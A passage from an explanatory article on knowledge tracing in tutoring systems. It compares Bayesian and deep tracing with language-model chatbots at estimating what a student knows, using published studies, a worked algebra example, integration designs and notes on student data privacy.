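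Later work supports the accuracy of such networks but not the need for this particular design. In 2025, Hooshyar and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.83 for one such network on another large dataset, higher than that of the language model they compared it with. In *Deep Knowledge Tracing is an implicit dynamic multidimensional item response theory model*, Vie and Kashima (2023) found that a simpler version could predict answers better on several datasets. They also noted that researchers know little about why the original works so well.

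The network is more accurate, but its estimates are harder to explain. If Ines's teacher asks why the Bayesian estimate is 0.30, the table above contains the whole answer. The network's 200 numbers have no names, and *Representation Learning of Auxiliary Concepts for Improved Student Modeling and Exercise Recommendation* (2025) points out that they give a teacher little to act on. The network also predicts answers to exercises instead of estimating knowledge, so *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing* (2019) estimated a student's knowledge of a skill by averaging the predictions for the questions on that skill that the student had answered.

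Early versions of the method sometimes lowered a student's predicted score after a right answer or raised it after a wrong one, and other researchers had to modify it to prevent this. The Bayesian estimate can also rise after a wrong answer. With *BEAGLE*'s settings, an estimate that starts at 0.10 rises to 0.26 if the student gets the first question wrong. But here the cause is clear from the formulas. The settings give every student a 25% chance of learning from each question, and a developer who thinks that is too high can lower it.

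The Bayesian method also needs less data, because developers have to estimate only four numbers per skill. Piech and colleagues say that their network needs large amounts of training data and suits an online platform better than a small classroom. A school or a small developer should therefore start with the Bayesian method, especially if teachers will have to defend its decisions. A platform with millions of answers can use a network to choose exercises and still show teachers a simpler estimate.

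### What the estimates leave out

Each method needs a student's scored answers in order, each labelled with its skill or exercise. According to *KT Learning Lab 1*, a set of course notes on Bayesian knowledge tracing, only the first attempt at each question normally counts, and developers usually treat a request for help as a wrong answer. Without these rules, a student who copied the last hint would appear to have learned the skill. A chatbot that gives away steps causes the same problem, because a right answer that Ines copied raises the estimate of her knowledge as much as one she worked out. Corbett and colleagues saw a milder form of this in classrooms, where students at neighbouring computers helped each other.

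An estimate of 0.30 also doesn't identify what Ines is doing wrong. She may be multiplying only the first term, while a classmate with the same estimate may be adding the 3 instead of multiplying by it. Both need practice with brackets, but with different explanations. If a tutor's domain model recognises common errors, it can store the type of mistake next to the estimate. Adak and colleagues add that mastery estimates give no information about a student's goals, confusion, frustration or engagement. Wrong answers affect the estimate in the same way whether the student doesn't understand or has stopped trying.

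The basic Bayesian method also doesn't allow for forgetting. If Ines reaches 0.98 in June, her estimate will still be 0.98 in September. *StanBKT* (2026), a paper on estimating the method's parameters, includes a fifth parameter for the chance of forgetting. Adding it means reconsidering the threshold too, because with a 5% chance of forgetting between questions, the estimate could never rise above 0.95 and no student would pass. A chance per question also doesn't account for how many weeks have passed, so a simple precaution is to ask a few review questions after a long break.

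The basic method also assumes that learning one skill has no effect on another, as *Sparse Binary Representation Learning for Knowledge Tracing* (2025) explains. This is false in algebra, where a student who can't multiply negative numbers will struggle with −2(x − 5) even if she understands brackets well. Deep knowledge tracing can learn such connections from the data.

Neither method can use free conversation directly. When Ines asks why the 4 needs multiplying too, her question is good evidence about what she doesn't understand, but it isn't a right or wrong answer. A person or program first has to decide which skill the question concerns and how to score it.

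## Testing whether a chatbot can track a student's knowledge

When Ines studies with a general-purpose chatbot, the language model has to judge what she knows from whatever text about her is in its context window, because no separate program estimates her knowledge through knowledge tracing. Researchers have tested how well models do this by asking them to predict a student's next answer, checking whether their estimates rise after right answers and fall after wrong ones, and removing information about the student to see whether the reply changes.

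### What a chatbot keeps between sessions

*From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), a paper on testing the long-term memory of AI assistants, explains that a language model's internal record of a conversation disappears when the conversation ends. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude make up for this with memory features, which save short notes about the user or search earlier chats and add the results to the prompt of a new chat. These features differ between products and change often, so anyone who relies on one should check the memory settings to see what it has saved.

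Suppose the chatbot has saved the note "Ines is learning linear equations and finds brackets hard." The note is useful, because without it the next chat would start from nothing. It still lacks most of what a learner model holds:

| What a tutor needs | Saved note | Learner model |
|---|---|---|
| An estimate for each skill | "Finds brackets hard" | Brackets 0.30, dividing both sides 0.92 |
| A rule for changing the estimate | None, so the note may stay the same after twenty right answers | A formula that runs after every answer |
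| The known error | Present only if a chat happened to mention it | "Multiplies only the first term", if the domain model recognises it |

The lack of a rule for updating old notes does the most damage over time. *From Recall to Forgetting* treats updating old information correctly as a separate ability from recalling it. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *RegulaTutor*, a paper on a tutoring system with long-term memory, that the record of a past error remains true after the student has overcome the difficulty, but further help with it may no longer be appropriate. If Ines learns to multiply out brackets in June, the chatbot may still send her back to them in September because of the old note.

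A high score on a memory benchmark doesn't show that a chatbot can track what a student knows. *MemOnce* (2026), a paper on memory software for language models, describes several of these benchmarks. One of them, LongMemEval, has 500 questions, each with about 115,000 tokens of earlier chats. It tests whether a model can recall facts, combine information from several sessions, keep track of dates and changed facts, and decline to answer when the chats don't contain the information. Other benchmarks cover the user's preferences. A model could pass all of these tests and recall that a student got an equation wrong on Tuesday, yet be unable to estimate how likely the student is to get the next one right.

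If a product instead puts Ines's whole record into the context window, the model still has to use that record to estimate what she knows. The tests below measure how well models do that.

### Predicting the next answer

Good estimates of what a student knows should predict what she does next. Researchers take records of real students, hide an answer, and have the model predict whether the student got it right. They usually report the AUC, the measure that Piech and colleagues used for deep knowledge tracing. Suppose a model gave Ines chances of 0.9 and 0.6 of correctly answering two questions that she got right, and 0.7 and 0.2 for two that she got wrong. If we pair each right answer with each wrong one, the right answer had the higher chance in three of the four pairs, all except 0.6 and 0.7, so the AUC is 3/4, or 0.75.

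The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. If the model had halved all four chances, the AUC would still be 0.75, but the tutor would predict that Ines would fail questions she can do. A proper test therefore also compares the average prediction with the share of questions that students got right.

In December 2025, Hooshyar and colleagues compared a deep knowledge tracing network with Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024. The data were about 450,000 answers that nearly 8,000 students gave in 2009 and 2010 on ASSISTments, an American mathematics platform for schools. The researchers trained the network on 80% of the students and tested both programs on 724 others. Llama received each student's earlier results in order, with the exercise number, the skill name, and whether the answer was right. It then output 1 or 0 for the next answer, and the researchers calculated a probability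 from the model's internal scores for those two tokens. They also tested a second copy of Llama after fine-tuning it (training it further) on the same student records as the network.

| | Deep knowledge tracing | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Right answers it predicted | 83% | 95% | 78% |
| Wrong answers it predicted | 64% | 20% | 64% |
| Average change in the estimate between attempts | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
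| Changes in the wrong direction | 41% | 50% | 45% |

Without fine-tuning, Llama predicted a correct answer in four out of every five cases where the student then made a mistake. Fine-tuning largely fixed this, but it took 198 hours on two high-end graphics processors, and the fine-tuned model still performed worse than a network that trained in 51 seconds on a modest processor.

One disadvantage for Llama in the comparison was that it received exercises as bare numbers, such as "Quiz 3948", so it could judge the difficulty of the next one only from the name of the skill. Hooshyar and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 and GLM-4, a Chinese model, matched deep knowledge tracing at predicting the next answer. Those models had the text of the exercises and a few examples. The study tested only single predictions, so it doesn't show whether the estimates would have stayed consistent over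 a long series of answers.

Text alone doesn't seem to be enough, however. In *FoundationalASSIST*, Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026) gave four open models from 2024 and 2025 the details that the older data lacked. For each past exercise, the prompt contained the full question, the student's actual answer, the skill, the time, and any hints the student used. Each model then made about 27,700 predictions for 500 students, mostly in grades 6 to 8. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.51 to 0.56, barely above the 0.5 of random guessing. The best model predicted 56.2% of the results correctly, compared with 51.3% for always predicting "right". The models did no better with 400 earlier answers in the prompt than with 50.

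These AUCs can't be compared with Hooshyar's because of how Worden and colleagues chose the test questions. From each block of ten exercises, they took the first one the student got right and the first one she got wrong. Strong and weak students therefore both get about half their test questions right, which removes the easiest clue, how well the student usually does. The researchers also compared the models only with the constant prediction, not with a knowledge tracing program, which might have struggled on this sample too. Still, the result shows that the models extracted very little from the details of the record.

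Those details matter for teaching. One exercise asks how many batches of spice mix a cook can make from 9 cups of chili powder if each batch needs ¾ of a cup. The answer is 12, and a student who writes 27 has probably multiplied 9 by 3 and ignored the rest of the fraction. When students gave a wrong answer, the best of the four models predicted exactly what they would write in only 13.5% of cases, and Llama 3.3 70B in 3.7%. The models were also poor at judging which of two questions better separates strong students from weak ones. All four were right less than half the time, perhaps because they treated harder questions as more informative, even though a tutor learns very little from a question that almost everybody fails.

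Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, estimate the chance that a student would get each step of a chemistry problem right. The data came from ten students at American universities who had spoken their thoughts aloud while solving problems in a tutoring program, and covered 630 steps, each preceded by a comment. The short prompt included only the student's latest comment, while the longer one also included the problem, the student's earlier entries and the program's feedback.

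The students got about 36% of the steps right. GPT-4.1 estimated their chance of success at 69% on average with the short prompt and 83% with the longer one, which gave it more information. The AUCs were 0.53 and 0.57. When the researchers asked for a right-or-wrong prediction instead of a probability, the overestimates shrank to 6 and 20 percentage points, but only about 54% and 53% of the predictions were correct. Predicting failure at every step would have been correct about 64% of the time. Estimates from two runs had a correlation of about 0.77, so averaging several runs would not have removed the error.

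Borchers and colleagues used only ten students and plain prompts, but the bias towards success also appeared in the other two studies. In Worden's test, Llama 3.3 70B recognised only 12.6% of the cases in which students failed, and the least biased model recognised 51%. Both teams suspect that the bias comes from the training text, which contains far more expert solutions than half-finished thoughts. GPT-4.1 wrote a confident solution to the whole problem when asked to continue the thinking of a student who had said only "Two atoms". A tutor with this bias would tend to move Ines on from brackets before she is ready.

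Anyone who repeats such a test with a newer model should compare its predictions with two baselines that a spreadsheet can calculate: the percentage of questions the student has answered correctly so far, and the percentage of all students who answer the question correctly. The model is no improvement on these baselines unless it predicts more accurately.

### Checking that the estimates move the right way

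As Ines works, a tutor also has to raise its estimate of her skill with brackets after a right answer and lower it after a wrong one. Hooshyar and colleagues counted how often successive estimates for the same skill moved against the student's answer. Llama's estimates did so 50% of the time, the rate a coin toss would produce. Fine-tuning reduced the figure to 45%. When one student correctly answered three questions in a row on multiplying and dividing integers, the fine-tuned model's estimate rose, fell to 50% after another right answer, and then rose to 85%.

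The winner, the deep knowledge tracing network, also did badly, with 41% of its changes going the wrong way. Some of these changes may have been reasonable. A student often practises other skills between two attempts at brackets, and the network uses those results too, so mistakes with negative numbers could rightly lower its estimate for brackets. The researchers did not separate such cases from errors in their count. With Ines's settings, the Bayesian method never lowers an estimate after a right answer.

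The size of the changes, which Hooshyar and colleagues call volatility, is harder to interpret. They regard large changes as a weakness, but these are a fault only when they go the wrong way. The chances that the Bayesian method predicted for Ines moved by about 0.24 from one question to the next, nearly as much as the fine-tuned model's 0.29, and every change went in the direction her answers indicated. Llama without fine-tuning had the opposite problem, because its estimates moved little and in no consistent direction, so they hardly responded to the student.

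Wrong predictions early in a student's record do the most harm, because the tutor has little other evidence to correct them. Hooshyar and colleagues divided each record into an early, a middle and a late part. In the early part, the network got 30% to 31% of its predictions wrong, depending on how erratic the student's results were, compared with 33% to 36% for the fine-tuned Llama and 39% to 41% for the original. The gap did not close with more evidence. For students whose results rarely switched between right and wrong, the network's error rate fell to 12% in the late part, while both versions of Llama still got about 25% wrong.

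A school can run a small version of this test without any student data. Someone gives the chatbot Ines's five results on brackets one at a time (right, wrong, right, right, right), asks after each one for the chance that she will get the next question right, and repeats this in ten new chats. The estimate should fall only after the wrong answer. If it falls after a right answer, or if the final estimates differ widely between chats, the school shouldn't let the chatbot decide when students stop practising.

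### Removing information about the student

An accurate estimate of a student's knowledge does little good unless it changes the tutor's reply. Borchers and Shou tested whether models' replies changed when information was removed from the prompt, using the 75 moments from sessions with the algebra tutor Lynnette. The full prompt for each moment included the student's correct steps, the wrong steps, the next step that Lynnette recommended, the skills involved, and any hints on the screen. They made five more versions of each prompt, each missing one of these items. They gave the resulting 450 prompts to Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o, which produced 1,350 replies.

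To measure whether a reply had changed, they converted each one into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then compared the replies produced with and without each item. The only reliable change in the fifteen comparisons was in Llama 3 70B's replies when the student's wrong steps were missing (p = 0.035, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 3.5% of the time). GPT-4o and the smaller Llama showed no reliable changes.

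Even the one positive result is doubtful. With fifteen independent comparisons and no real effects, the chance that at least one would give a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%.

However, the test could easily have missed real changes. As a baseline, Borchers and Shou shuffled the replies and paired them at random, so most of the random pairs came from different moments and often different problems. Removing an item therefore counted only if it changed the reply more than switching to another moment typically did. The remaining items also made up for the missing one. For example, a model that isn't given the skill name "distribute-multiplication" can still work it out from the equation and the wrong step. Some good advice, such as asking the student to explain her thinking, also suits almost any moment. The study is therefore weak evidence that the models ignored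 the student, but it gives no sign that they adapted to her as closely as Lynnette does.

Changing the information about a student is a better test than deleting it, provided that the change ought to alter the reply. Ines's message, in which she writes 6x + 4 instead of 6x + 12, can stay the same. In one version, the prompt shows that she made this mistake in all of her last four problems, which gives her an estimate of 0.11. In the other, it shows the five answers that raised her estimate to 0.98. The tester collects ten replies to each version, and a teacher who can't see the record sorts them into replies that treat the mistake as a slip and replies that teach the rule again. If both versions produce the same mixture, the record makes no difference to the teaching. Ten replies to the same prompt also show how much the wording varies by chance, which is a fairer basis for comparison than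 replies about other students.

Few developers report a test of this kind. Adak and colleagues reviewed 88 studies of tutors built on language models and found only 20 with an explicit estimate of the learner's state, 14 of which used the estimate to choose what the tutor did next. Only nine also had an explicit teaching policy and measured some result for the learner or the task. They argue that researchers should test directly whether the estimate affects what the tutor does, because giving a tutor information about the learner doesn't guarantee that it will personalise anything.

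### Newer models and longer records

Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o and Llama 3, and the best evidence on current ones comes from LongTutor, a July 2026 benchmark. Each case contains 199 records of a learner's past work and a new question. The model must answer factual questions about the records, diagnose the learner's difficulty, and write a teaching reply, which another language model scores from 1 to 5. Li and colleagues tested 2026 models on 1,000 cases with reference answers from human annotators.

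| Model, working alone | Questions about the record | Diagnosis | Teaching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 41.5% | 48.2% | 3.11 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 57.4% | 45.5% | 3.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9% | 37.7% | 3.56 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 20.0% | 29.7% | 2.63 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 56.4% | 29.3% | 3.03 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.2% | 25.8% | 3.05 |

No model diagnosed even half the learners correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol solved nearly all of the truss problems but correctly diagnosed only 37.7% of the learners. Finding facts in the record is a separate ability from diagnosing the learner. DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash answered many more of the factual questions than DeepSeek-V4 Pro but made far fewer correct diagnoses.

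A buyer who looks only at teaching scores could miss this. When Li and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4 Pro inside DeepTutor, a tutoring program with its own memory, its teaching score rose from 3.11 to 3.89, the second highest in the comparison, but its diagnoses got worse, falling from 48.2% to 37.9%. The judge evidently rewarded qualities other than diagnosing the student correctly.

Better memory software helps some models more than others. RegulaTutor looks up the relevant records, counts right and wrong answers for each concept, and gives the model a summary with links to the evidence. It raised diagnosis scores by an average of 3.4 percentage points across the five larger models, although Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 45.5% to 37.6%. Qwen3.5-4B, a smaller model, rose from 29.7% to 50.8%, higher than any of the larger models scored without RegulaTutor. Much of the summary comes from fixed rules,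 such as treating a concept as a repeated difficulty once the learner has got it wrong at least twice. The small model's gain suggests that simple counting can do part of the work that larger models do badly from the raw record. Li and colleagues warn that the confidence values in these rules are engineering choices, not calibrated probabilities, so they can't replace a learner model's estimates.

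LongTutor gives the model a finished record. Many people who use chatbots to learn have no record, so the tutor has to work out what they know during the conversation. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (Tio, Sinha and Varakantham, 2026) tested this with simulated students on ten topics, such as tariffs and sanctions. Each topic was divided into subtopics, some of which a student has to master before others. Mastering a subtopic took a varying number of successful exchanges, which the tutor did not know. The tutor had 100 turns to choose subtopics, ask questions, and judge from the replies when to move on.

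GPT-5 mini brought the simulated student to mastery of the whole topic in one of 30 sessions, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in seven. A program that picked subtopics at random succeeded in 28% of its sessions, though it had a slight advantage because it did not have to hold a conversation. In the second half of the sessions, Gemini increasingly jumped straight to the final topic or produced output that the software couldn't use.

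The models' main difficulty seems to have been estimating the student's knowledge, since they planned lessons well when given that information. Tio and colleagues attribute the failures more broadly to the strain of choosing the order, conducting the dialogue and estimating the student's knowledge all at once. But in a control condition, they repeated the sessions with a prompt that included the number of exchanges needed to master each subtopic, which the models hadn't been told before. The two models still had to choose the order and ask the questions, and both succeeded in all 30 sessions, taking only 3% to 8% more turns than the most efficient possible tutor. The gain would be smaller in a classroom, because real students don't master a topic after a fixed number of exchanges and no real tutor could have such exact information.

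## Connecting a learner model to a language model

Tio and colleagues gave their models exact information about a student. No real tutor can have that, but a tracer (a program that does knowledge tracing) can estimate it. Developers have connected language models to such estimates in several ways, which differ in what makes the estimate and what acts on it.

| Design | What makes the estimate | What acts on it |
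|---|---|---|
| Labelled conversation | A tracer, using labels that a language model gives each turn | Any part of the tutor the developer connects |
| Estimate in the prompt | A tracer, using scored exercises | The language model, when it writes a reply |
| Program-chosen exercise | A tracer, using scored exercises | A program that picks the exercise, which the language model then explains |
| Written profile | The language model, in its own notes | The language model |

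### Labelling the conversation

A knowledge tracing model can use a conversation only after a person or program has labelled it. *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues using LLMs* (Scarlatos, Baker and Lan, 2024) used GPT-4o to label tutoring conversations. For each turn, GPT-4o chose the relevant skills from the Common Core mathematics standards, which are widely used in the United States, and marked the student's reply right, wrong or not applicable. Three former mathematics teachers checked 166 turns and accepted 93% of the right-or-wrong labels. They rated the skill labels 3.3 out of 4 on average.

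Labels will probably be less accurate in live tutoring. GPT-4o labelled each conversation after it had ended, so it could see how the tutor had reacted to each answer. On the last turn, which has no tutor reply after it, its label was correct in only 76% of conversations. A live tutor always labels the latest turn, so 76% is the better estimate of its accuracy. The last turns are also hard for people. In the 30 conversations the teachers checked, they labelled 86% of the last turns correctly and GPT-4o labelled 83% correctly. Many of GPT-4o's mistakes involved arithmetic, which a calculator can check.

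Even with correct labels, a tracer may have little data. One dataset of 153 conversations between real students and the chatbot Khanmigo contained only 623 labelled turns, spread over 164 skills. The Bayesian method and deep knowledge tracing predicted the students' next replies with AUCs of about 0.53, close to guessing. A version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to read the conversation itself reached 0.66. It could use the difficulty of the tutor's next question, which the labels did not record.

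Huang, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues*, made that difficulty explicit. Their fine-tuned Llama produces one number for the student's ability, θ, and another for the difficulty of the next question, d. A standard formula from educational testing combines them:

- Chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − d)))

α sets how strongly the gap between a student's ability and a question's difficulty affects the chance of a correct answer. With α = 1, a student whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and a student one unit above it has a 73% chance. If Ines can answer "What is 3 times 4?" but can't expand 3(2x + 4), the second question's higher difficulty can explain this without any change to her estimated ability.

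On conversations between real students and tutors on the Eedi platform, the AUC rose only slightly, from 0.649 for the earlier fine-tuned model to 0.653. The argument for the method is that a teacher can read its two numbers, but one of the researchers' examples casts doubt on the ability estimate. A student answered only one of five questions correctly, yet the estimate rose from 0.22 to 0.63. Huang and colleagues interpret this as learning under the tutor's guidance. The estimate may instead climb as a conversation goes on, whatever the student says. If so, a tutor that relied on it would move this student on too early.

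Labelling conversations makes most sense as a supplement to scored exercises, and a tutor that has both should give the exercises more weight.

### Writing the estimate into the prompt

The easiest way to connect the two models is to add the tracer's estimate to the language model's prompt. *TutorLLM* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a browser extension. The extension collects the text and video captions of an online course, runs a tracer on the student's answers, and passes the course material and the tracer's estimate to GPT-4, which answers questions and recommends further study.

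Thirty first-year students on a linear algebra course at the University of Southampton took part in a two-week trial of TutorLLM. One group used TutorLLM throughout, one used ordinary ChatGPT, and one switched from ChatGPT to TutorLLM after a week. Their average test scores were 74.5, 72.0 and 72.8, respectively. Differences of this size would arise by chance almost half the time (p = 0.46), so the 5% gain in quiz scores in the paper's summary is not good evidence of an effect. Even a clear gain could not have been attributed to the tracer, because TutorLLM users also got the course text and study recommendations.

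The weakness of this design is that the language model may not use the estimate. Borchers and Shou found that removing information about the student from the prompt changed models' replies little. If the prompt says only "brackets: 0.30", the model has to work out how that number should affect what it says next, so it is safer for ordinary code to do this and give the model an instruction.

### One mistake, from estimate to reply

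Suppose a program chooses Ines's exercises and also writes the instruction. The tracer estimates her skill with brackets at 0.69 when she turns 3(2x + 4) − 2 = 16 into 6x + 4 − 2 = 16. An algebra program finds that the new line has a different solution, and the domain model matches the line to a known error, multiplying only the first term in the brackets. The tracer lowers its estimate for brackets to 0.30. It leaves its estimate for dividing both sides unchanged because she hasn't reached that step.

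The program then applies its rule for choosing exercises, which might be to practise the weakest skill below 0.95 with as few other difficulties as possible. It picks 4(x + 3) = 20. Ines will get x = 2 if she multiplies out correctly, but x = 17/4 if she makes her earlier error and writes 4x + 3 = 20, so her answer will show whether she repeated it. The unaided chatbot's choice, 5x + 3 = 18, would have given no evidence about brackets.

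Next, the program fills in an instruction for the language model: "Ines has probably not learned to multiply out brackets. She multiplied only the first term. Ask one question that directs her to the 4. Do not write the corrected line. Once she has corrected it, give her 4(x + 3) = 20 to solve." The chatbot writes, "The 3 turned your 2x into 6x. What does it do to the 4?"

Ines answers 12 and fixes the line. The tracer does not count the correction, because she had help. It next updates after her first attempt at the new equation. If she gets it right, its estimate for her returns to 0.69.

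If her estimate had been 0.98 before the same mistake, it would have fallen only to 0.89, and the instruction would have been to ask her to recheck the line without explaining brackets. In both cases, the language model's job is to put a decision into words and answer whatever she asks next.

### A five-month trial of program-chosen exercises

The best evidence for any of these designs comes from Taipei. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in a Python course at ten high schools from January to June 2025. The researchers randomly assigned each student to a fixed order of problems, from easy to hard, or to a program that chose the difficulty of each next problem. All the students watched the same lectures and used the same GPT-4o chatbot, which was prompted not to give direct answers. They also drew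 on the same bank of 40 problems in each of ten modules, and usually had to solve 15 per module.

The basic Bayesian method didn't suit this course because students could resubmit until their code worked. Everybody eventually got every problem right, and hardly anybody did so on the first try. The researchers instead had a language model read each student's submissions and count the serious attempts, ignoring those that fixed only a typo or the spacing. The number of serious attempts explained 14% of the variation in students' results, compared with 8% for the total number of submissions.

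The program describes a student by the number of serious attempts she would need on a standard problem. This number, E, starts high and falls towards a floor, c, as she practises:

- New E = c + (E − c) × e^(−τ(1.2 + a))

Here τ is the student's learning speed and a is the difficulty of the problem she has just solved, from 0 (easy) to 3 (very hard). If she starts with E = 4, c = 1 and τ = 0.2, her E falls to about 3.4 after an easy problem and would fall to 2.3 after a very hard one. Harder problems therefore teach more under this formula, but they also take more attempts, with about three predicted for the easy problem and eight for the very hard one.

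Nobody knows a new student's speed or floor, so the program keeps a list of possible values taken from earlier students. After each problem, it gives more weight to the values that predicted the student's number of attempts well, much as the Bayesian method weighs "knows the skill" against "doesn't". It then simulates the next ten problems 50 times for each of the four difficulties and picks the difficulty that keeps the student closest to a target level. The researchers set the targets by hand. The student in the example would move to medium problems once E had covered 40% of the distance to its floor, which takes three easy problems.

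At the end of the course, students took a written exam at school without digital devices. Those whose problems the program chose scored 0.15 SD higher, with a margin of error from about 0.02 to 0.28 SD. A gain of 0.15 SD would move a student from the middle of the comparison group to about its 56th percentile. Chung and colleagues equate the gain with six to nine months of schooling, but that conversion uses a World Bank benchmark for general skills, and gains are usually larger on an exam that covers a course's own material.

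The result depends on which students are included. The main analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 who enrolled. It leaves out 94 who took no exam, 29 flagged for cheating, and 154 final-year students whose shorter course was half over before the program started working for them. With the final-year students included, the gain is about 0.115 SD and no longer statistically significant at the usual threshold. Leaving them out is reasonable, since they hardly received the treatment, but a school that buys such a system may also run into delays. The same team's 2024 pilot failed to update its estimates as planned, and late integration with the government's learning platform spoiled a parallel trial at a university.

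Beginners gained 0.22 SD, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. Students with program-chosen problems solved the same number of problems as those without, but they spent more time, made more attempts, and asked the chatbot more often for explanations and less often for answers. A statistical analysis attributes nearly all of the gain to the extra effort, but the researchers did not assign effort at random, so differences in motivation could explain some of the link between effort and gain.

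Only the order of the problems differed, so the trial isolates the effect of choosing problems for each student when everyone already has a chatbot. It had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show what the chatbot contributed. The chatbot received the problem, its difficulty and a sample solution, but not the program's estimate of the student, so the trial also doesn't test whether a tutor teaches better with that estimate in its prompt. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot one of three teaching styles and found no significant difference between them.

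The trial also doesn't show that the signals from the language model were necessary. In the researchers' simulations, the program scored 0.942 out of 1 for matching the target difficulty when it used those signals to make its first guess about a student, and 0.935 when it didn't. A simpler program might have produced much of the gain, and a developer with a small budget should probably try one before building the full system.

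### Letting the language model write its own profile

In some tutors, the language model keeps notes on the student in place of a tracer. *DeepTutor* (2026) describes one such system. Before each session, the software adds excerpts from the student's profile and earlier work to the prompt. Afterward, it stores a structured record of the session and uses that record to update the profile.

A written profile can record details that a tracer can't, such as "confuses a bracket with a pair of separate terms" or "prefers to see a number example first", and it doesn't need a list of skills. But the language model decides what to write, and a wrong note affects every later session. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of software with long-term memory, describes two typical errors. The tutor may record a skill as mastered and never lower the estimate when the student forgets it, or it may replace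 a note about a misconception before checking that the student has overcome it.

A wrong entry is also easier to undo in a tracer. If a teacher finds that the software marked one of Ines's answers wrongly, she can correct the mark and recalculate every later estimate in a moment. She can't do this with a profile that a model has rewritten twenty times. DeepTutor also lowered DeepSeek-V4 Pro's diagnosis score on the LongTutor benchmark. A developer who wants written notes should therefore use them for preferences and misconceptions, store each one with the date and the answer that prompted it, and use a tracer to estimate mastery.

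### Checking that the connection works

A tutor can have a good tracer and a good language model and still teach every student the same way. To check for this, a tester changes the tracer's estimate of what the student knows, keeps the conversation the same, and compares what the tutor does.

When a program chooses the exercises, a tester can check in a few minutes whether the learner model's estimates affect the choice. The tester enters mastery estimates for brackets from 0.05 to 0.98 and records the exercise the program picks for each. If the exercise never changes, or changes only at 0.95, the estimate has little influence.

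The tester can again have a teacher sort the language model's replies without seeing the estimates. This time the replies are to Ines's 6x + 4, ten generated with an estimate of 0.30 and ten with 0.98. If nine of the first ten teach the rule and only three of the second ten do, a gap that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. With eight and three, it would arise 7% of the time, so the tester should generate more replies before deciding. Passing this test shows only that the estimate changes the tutor's behaviour. Finding out whether students learn more as a result takes a trial like the one in Taipei.

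Researchers seldom connect all the parts. The October 2026 audit by Adak and colleagues counted which parts of a tutor appeared in 88 studies:

| Part of the tutor | Studies |
|---|---|
| Explicit teaching policy | 62 |
| Some result for the learner or the task | 34 |
| Explicit learner model | 20 |
| Learner model used to choose an action | 14 |
| Learner model, action, policy and result together | 9 |

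Six of the 20 studies with a learner model never used it to choose an action, including the two on tracing from conversations. Nine studies connected all the parts, but this does not mean the parts worked. In Borchers and Shou's study, one of the nine, the replies barely responded to the student. Of the nine, only the Taipei trial measured learning in human students. The classifications are also debatable, since the audit records no result for TutorLLM, although its users took 15 tests. But reclassifying a few studies would not change the general pattern that teaching policies are common and connections to a learner model are rare.

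### How the connection fails

One wrong label can change the tutor's plan. If the software marks Ines's 6x + 4 as right, her estimate rises from 0.69 to 0.92 instead of falling to 0.30, and one more right answer ends her practice with brackets. In the conversations that Scarlatos and colleagues studied, GPT-4o sometimes labelled a reply as correct when a tutor asked whether a student knew a concept and the student said no. It also tended to list too few skills for a turn, so evidence about some skills was not recorded.

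A developer who has measured the error rate can build it into the tracer. If one label in ten is wrong, a student who knows the skill appears to slip with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 instead of 0.10, and one who doesn't know it appears to guess correctly with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 instead of 0.20. With those settings, the estimate for Ines rises from 0.69 to 0.89 after a "right" label, or falls from 0.69 to 0.42 after a "wrong" one. Each label moves the estimate less than it would without the correction, so she needs more answers to reach 0.95, which is reasonable when the labels are noisy.

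**Drift over long sessions.** A tutor may follow an instruction at first and gradually stop. Adak and colleagues cite a study in which models tutoring Spanish were prompted to write at a set proficiency level but moved away from it as the conversation went on. This is probably because the initial instruction makes up less and less of the text the model processes. Nobody seems to have measured how fast a mathematics tutor drifts from a learner model's estimate.

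The simplest precaution is to resend the instruction, with the current estimate, every time the student writes. The Taipei software did something similar when it attached the current problem and its solution to each question for the chatbot. Testers should also run the check with fixed conversations at both turn 2 and turn 40, because a short test would miss the problem.

**New students.** A tracer has little evidence about a new student. The Khanmigo conversations contained only about four labelled turns each, and the data did not show which conversations came from the same student. Tutors therefore have to use information from other students. Ines's starting value of 0.30 came from earlier students' records. The Taipei program based its initial guess on a survey and, in later modules, on the student's work in earlier ones. In simulations, starting without past data reduced the match to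 the target difficulty from 0.942 to 0.843.

A first guess based on a survey can also be unfair to a student who underrates herself. A short starting test, with two or three questions on each important skill, takes a few minutes and replaces the guess with an estimate based on her answers. Two right answers on brackets would raise the estimate for Ines from 0.30 to 0.92.

### Keeping records on children

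The designs need very different amounts of personal data. The Bayesian method can work from a code identifying the student, the skill, whether the answer was right, and the date. The Taipei platform logged every code edit, submission and chat message with the time, because its estimates depended on them. A written profile may contain anything a child mentions to the chatbot, including illness or trouble at home.

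In Taipei, students logged in through the government's school accounts, and the researchers saw only data without names, in line with Taiwan's Personal Data Protection Act. Schools elsewhere can copy this arrangement, in which the school keeps the list linking codes to names and the tutor's developer never receives it.

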